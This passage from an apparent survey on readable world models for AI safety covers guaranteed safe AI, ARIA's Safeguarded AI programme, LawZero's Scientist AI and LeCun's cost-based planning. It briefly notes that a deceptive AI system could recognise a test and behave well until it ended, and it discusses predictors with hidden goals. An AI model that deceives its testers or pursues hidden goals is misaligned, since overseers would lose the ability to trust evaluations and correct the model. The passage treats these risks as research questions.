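where θ(z) is a list of simple terms, such as 1, z₁, z₂, z₁² and z₁z₂, and Ξ is a table of coefficients. Training pushes most of the coefficients towards zero, so that each equation keeps only a few terms.

The pendulum would suit this format, apart from needing an extra term for the torque. With c and s for the cosine and sine of its angle and ω for its angular velocity, the textbook law becomes

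dc/dt = −ωs

ds/dt = ωc

dω/dt = (g/L)s + u/(mL²)

and no term multiplies more than two variables together. The equations for a pole on a cart involve division by a quantity that depends on the angle, so a short list of products can only approximate them.

Schmidt and colleagues tested the equations on 71 chaotic systems, whose paths are very sensitive to their starting point, rather than on either task. None of the systems involved actions or camera images. The model received 50 numbers that mixed the true variables in a complicated way. Equations did about as well as a neural network. At the highest level of random disturbance, a linear formula typically recovered 97 percent of the variation in the true state from the model with equations and 98 percent from the one with a network. Without disturbance, the figures were about 70 and 80 percent.

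Making the dynamics readable reduced accuracy only slightly on these systems, but the researchers supplied some information about the true systems. They specified how many variables could be multiplied together in each of the model's terms. They print the recovered equations for only one system, which they chose from the ten with the most consistent rollouts because different training runs agreed on it best. To write those equations in familiar variables, they also had to align the latent state with the true one, which an analyst studying an unknown system could not do.

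### What each design gains and loses

The table compares these results with those of the readable world models described earlier. Prior knowledge counts as a drawback because someone must have it before training begins.

| Design | Measured gain | Measured loss | Kind of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models for noisy tables | Short enough to fit on a page | Often little or none | Task performance, if any |
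| Concept-based classifiers | Predictions pass through named concepts | Often lower accuracy, depending on the concepts | Task performance and prior knowledge |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Circuits about 16 times smaller | 100 to 1,000 times more computation | Computation |
| world2vec with a neural network | More faithful rollouts with 0.3 million parameters | 232 on CartPole, against about 895 | Task performance, but not because of readability |
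| world2vec with equations | Explicit laws for chaotic systems | Slightly worse recovery of the state | Accuracy and prior knowledge |
| Concept-Grounded World Model | Perfect recognition after 40 steps, and rules that people can edit | People must write every rule | Prior knowledge |
| VisualPatchWorld's programs | Editable physics, and slightly higher average success than LeWorldModel | 76 percent success at pushing a block, against 96 percent | Task performance and prior knowledge |

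These losses can't be measured on a common scale. A hundredfold increase in computation is feasible for a model of a pendulum but not for a leading language model. Prior knowledge is easy to supply for a game whose rules somebody wrote, but nobody could supply a complete list of rules for a city. The theoretical conflict between efficiency and readability doesn't provide a common scale either, because it concerns the smallest exact model and none of these systems is exact.

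### The missing comparison

Nobody seems to have trained a large world model both with and without a readable transition model, using the same data and the same amount of compute. Existing comparisons change several things at once. VisualPatchWorld and LeWorldModel differ in how they process images as well as in how they represent physics, and world2vec differs from DreamerV3 in its training data, objective and planner. The readable designs have also been tested in easy environments. Researchers have yet to show that sparse weights, learned equations or named concepts can work in a world model that learns from varied real video and predicts the effects of actions.

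DreamerV3 would be a good place to start because it already handles many different tasks. Researchers could replace its transition model with weight-sparse versions of several sizes and record the reward, circuit size and computation for each. If the larger sparse versions matched the original's reward on every task, readability would require more computation but would not reduce task performance. If they matched it on simple tasks like Pendulum but the gap grew as the environments became more complicated, closing that gap might take more computation than is practical.

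## How much understanding the safety uses require

A developer who wants to see how a robot behaves in a simulated kitchen may not care how the simulator works, but an inspector certifying that the robot's plans are safe needs to know what the world model assumes. Part of the disagreement between the four views comes from these differences in purpose. Four uses are especially relevant to safety: testing an agent in simulation, proving that a plan is safe, getting honest answers from a predictor, and limiting what a planner can choose.

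### Testing an agent in a simulated world

In a simulated test, the agent acts, the world model generates the outcomes, and people watch for bad behaviour. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), Ctrl-World's developers hope to use it, a learned simulator of robots handling objects, for "scalable policy evaluation". Testers don't have to read the simulator's latent state, because even a model whose states describe no possible world can generate the right outcomes, as the theorems on simulated test worlds showed. They only need to recognise bad outcomes and know that the simulator is accurate for the actions the agent takes.

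Testing supports only limited conclusions, however good the simulator is. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, which suggests that it fails less than once per million miles. But a car that failed once per million miles on average would have a 37 percent chance of passing this test, and an engineer could be 95 percent confident only that the rate was below three per million. The result also holds only while conditions stay the same. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, and that a deceptive AI system could recognise a test and behave well until it was over.

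### Proving that a plan is safe

For high-risk AI systems, Dalrymple and colleagues want a mathematical guarantee. Their approach, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts:

- The world model describes how the AI system's outputs would affect its environment, and how uncertain those effects are.
- The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't. Ideally it also produces a certificate that others can check.

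For a controller that balances a pole, the guarantee might be

P(the pole tilts more than 20° within an hour) ≤ 0.000001 for every model in M

where M is a set of world models that use the textbook equation with slightly different lengths, masses and amounts of friction. The controller itself can be an unreadable neural network. People have to understand the world model instead, because the proof is worthless if the equation is wrong or the real pole is longer than any in M.

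Someone must therefore be able to state the rule by which the environment changes and know when it stops applying, as well as decode the current state. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, considers a self-driving car that engineers have approved for certain conditions. A predictive model may have learned that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but the engineers also need to know what visibility their safety argument assumed and what the car should do when conditions get worse. Zou notes that such assumptions often remain outside the model.

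Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide, from level 0 to level 5. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1. At level 3, human experts have fully audited a causal model, possibly one generated with the help of machine learning. At level 4, someone has proved that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write world models as programs, which might reach level 2, 3 or 4 depending on how thoroughly people audited them. The game programs that left out a tie-break rule show how hard such an audit can be.

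### Environments too complex to model

Critics can object that the real world is too complex for anyone to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in 10,000, the guaranteed probability of safety is about 90 percent over 1,000 steps. But a robot that acts 25 times a second takes 100,000 steps in little more than an hour, and the guaranteed probability is then less than one in 20,000. The robot may be far safer than that, since many errors do no harm, but the proof wouldn't show it. Calculating the guarantee also requires knowing ε.

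They also argue that an AI system that can reliably carry out a complicated and dangerous plan must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is persuasive about accuracy but not about readability, because the system's own model might be as hard to read as the billion unlabelled connections Byrnes imagined. Finally, they reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is an advantage over ordinary testing, though explicit assumptions can still be too weak to prove anything useful.

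People are the hardest part of the environment to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate, and accept that the trade-off may be fundamental. They suggest listing everything a person might do, without probabilities, and having the verifier check the plan against each possibility. This could make the system perform worse. For example, a model in which a pedestrian may step into the road at any moment is easy to read, but a car that has to be safe whatever every pedestrian does might have to drive at walking pace.

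### ARIA's turn to software

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this approach since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple initially directed. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could be useful in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

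In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI systems. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary abilities anyway. Dalrymple's successor, Nora Ammann, reports in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million has moved from that work to software tools, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which ends in late 2027, now starts with cybersecurity. According to its programme page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA is giving £22 million to eight projects that test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware correct.

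Software is a good place to start because a program's code largely determines what it will do, so researchers don't have to learn most of the world model from data. An earlier American project showed that formally verified software, including software on a helicopter, could withstand sustained attack. Success with software would show that AI makes proofs easier to produce, but not that anyone can model a hospital. Ammann hopes to extend the work to medical devices, energy grids and scientific models later.

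The programme has also narrowed what people need to read. If AI agents write the proofs and a small trusted checker verifies them, people can concentrate on the specifications and assumptions. Ammann wants tools that show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

### A predictor that reasons in statements

Yoshua Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million in philanthropic funding, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero is developing Scientist AI, a predictor that would answer questions honestly and have no goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design.

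Its variables are statements in ordinary language, mathematics or code, each either true or false. Before training, the system separates facts from claims. If a guard writes that the diamond is still in the vault, the system records only that the guard wrote this. Only direct measurements, completed computations, proofs and the like count as observed facts. The predictor has to treat "the diamond is in the vault" as an unknown that may help to explain the guard's message.

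The predictor can answer a query directly, in one pass through the network, or more slowly:

1. Someone supplies a statement, y, and a context, x.
2. A second component, the Explainer, proposes other statements that may bear on y.
3. The predictor estimates how probable those statements are, and how probable y would be given each combination of true and false.
4. It averages the results and returns the probability of y, and it can also return the statements it used.

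With a single extra statement, z, the average is

Q(y | x) = Q(z | x) × Q(y | x, z) + Q(not z | x) × Q(y | x, not z)

Suppose x is the camera footage, y is "the diamond is in the vault", and z is "someone has put a picture in front of the camera". If z has probability 0.3, and y has probability 0.05 with a picture and 0.99 without one, the overall probability of y is 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.99, or about 0.71. A person who saw this calculation would know to check the camera.

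This use requires the statements to have their literal meaning, but the network that assigns the probabilities can remain unreadable. People could ask separately whether the diamond is in the vault and whether a guard would say it is. But people's beliefs also explain what they write, so the network might treat "the diamond is in the vault" as meaning that well-informed people believe it, and become another human simulator. Bengio and colleagues expect the network to learn the factual meaning because one fact can explain many separate claims, though they present this as a premise that needs testing. They also accept that the network may contain knowledge that it can't express in words.

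### When some knowledge stays hidden

Their safety argument does not depend on bringing all of that knowledge out. To cause the kind of harm they have in mind, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way, usually across many answers. Training never rewards it for what happens after people use its answers, so training has no direct reason to favour such a pattern. Under stated assumptions, they prove that

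P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues define R by grouping all possible predictors by training loss and taking the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. They argue that both numbers are small, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says they have proposed experiments to test the assumptions.

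The theorem covers only hidden goals. An honest predictor could still miss a danger because it had too little data, and people could misuse its answers.

LawZero also wants to use the predictor as a guardrail for other AI systems. The paper's rule for the predictor's own answers is to withhold one if

log-odds(harm if released) − log-odds(harm if withheld) > α

If releasing an answer would raise the chance of harm from 0.1 to 1 percent, the natural logarithm of that chance would rise by about 2.3, so a guardrail with a threshold of 2 would block the answer. How well the guardrail works depends on how accurate the predicted chances are. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) examined a related approach, in which language-model agents used a world model's predictions to avoid harm. Giving the predictions more influence did not steadily improve safety. The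 benefit varied between models and environments, and the stricter guardrails could reduce task completion and cost much more to run.

So far the published case for Scientist AI is mainly mathematical. The July 2026 paper lists requirements for the stage that separates facts from claims, but gives no complete algorithm for it. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, reports that critics doubt the design would be as sound in practice as in theory and fear it will arrive too late to matter.

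### Checking predicted outcomes against costs

Yann LeCun, a co-founder of the company AMI Labs, bases a different safety argument on planning. The system predicts the outcomes of possible actions and chooses the actions with the lowest cost. In simplified form, it minimises

‖ẑ(H) − z_goal‖² + Σ c(ẑ(t))

where ẑ(t) is the predicted latent state after t steps, H is the last step, z_goal is the encoding of the desired outcome, and c is a cost that is high for dangerous states. LeCun says of such systems that "by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals", as VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world* reports. At most this is true of the outcomes the system predicts. The previous tests of wrong predicted consequences show how far those can be from the real ones.

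The goal term needs no readable state. The planner in *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) compares predicted latent states with the encoding of a goal. The safety term is harder because no single image can represent every way of spilling hot water on someone, so somebody has to supply a function that recognises danger in a latent state. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) adds a decoder for this purpose to LeWorldModel, whose training includes no direct information about physical states or safety. The decoder identifies unsafe areas from the encoder's usual summary of the whole scene and its separate tokens for each image patch.

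LeCun's planner therefore does not need a fully readable state, but every danger that the cost function covers has to be decodable. The decoder must also work on predicted states, including unusual ones, because a planner searching for low costs will tend to find the states where the decoder is wrong. A decoder also cannot recover what the encoder has discarded. AMI Labs wants its models to ignore unpredictable details, and the *Flow Policies* encoder keeps only what affects the next state. The word "poison" on a bottle does not affect how the bottle moves, so such an encoder might drop it.

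A model that plans at several levels takes more work to interpret. French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) reports that H-JEPA, published in October 2026, raised success in a simulated maze from 18 to 73 percent with three levels of prediction. Each level passes subgoals to the one below and has its own latent space, so a danger detector trained for one level might not work at another.

### What each use requires

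| Use | What people must understand | What can stay unreadable |
|---|---|---|
| Testing in simulation | The outcomes the agent causes | The whole world model |
| Proving a plan safe | The world model's rules and assumptions, and the specification | The AI system that makes the plan |
| Scientist AI | The statements it uses | The network that assigns probabilities |
| LeCun's planner | What each cost function measures | Most of the latent state |

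A developer who only uses a simulator to test agents has little reason to accept a slower or weaker one just because it is readable. For LeCun's planner, a reliable detector for each danger would be more useful than a translation of the whole latent state. Proving safety requires the most understanding, though Dalrymple and colleagues allow strict models of engineered parts, such as sensors, to be combined with looser models of people.

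### What outsiders can check

Outsiders also need access to whatever the safety argument depends on. ARIA's tools will be open source or permissively licensed by default, although sensitive or commercial parts of the applications it funds may stay private. LawZero has published its proofs along with a list of what they leave out.

AMI Labs has investors to satisfy. The newsletter siliconsandstudio, in *TECH-EXTRA*, reports that the company raised $1.03 billion in its seed round without a mature product to sell. Its public statement says its systems will plan "subject to safety guardrails", but doesn't describe them. The company promises open publications and open-source software, and the H-JEPA paper came with code that lets other researchers repeat the maze experiment. To judge whether a system in a factory or hospital was safe, they would also need its cost functions and the data used to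 test them.
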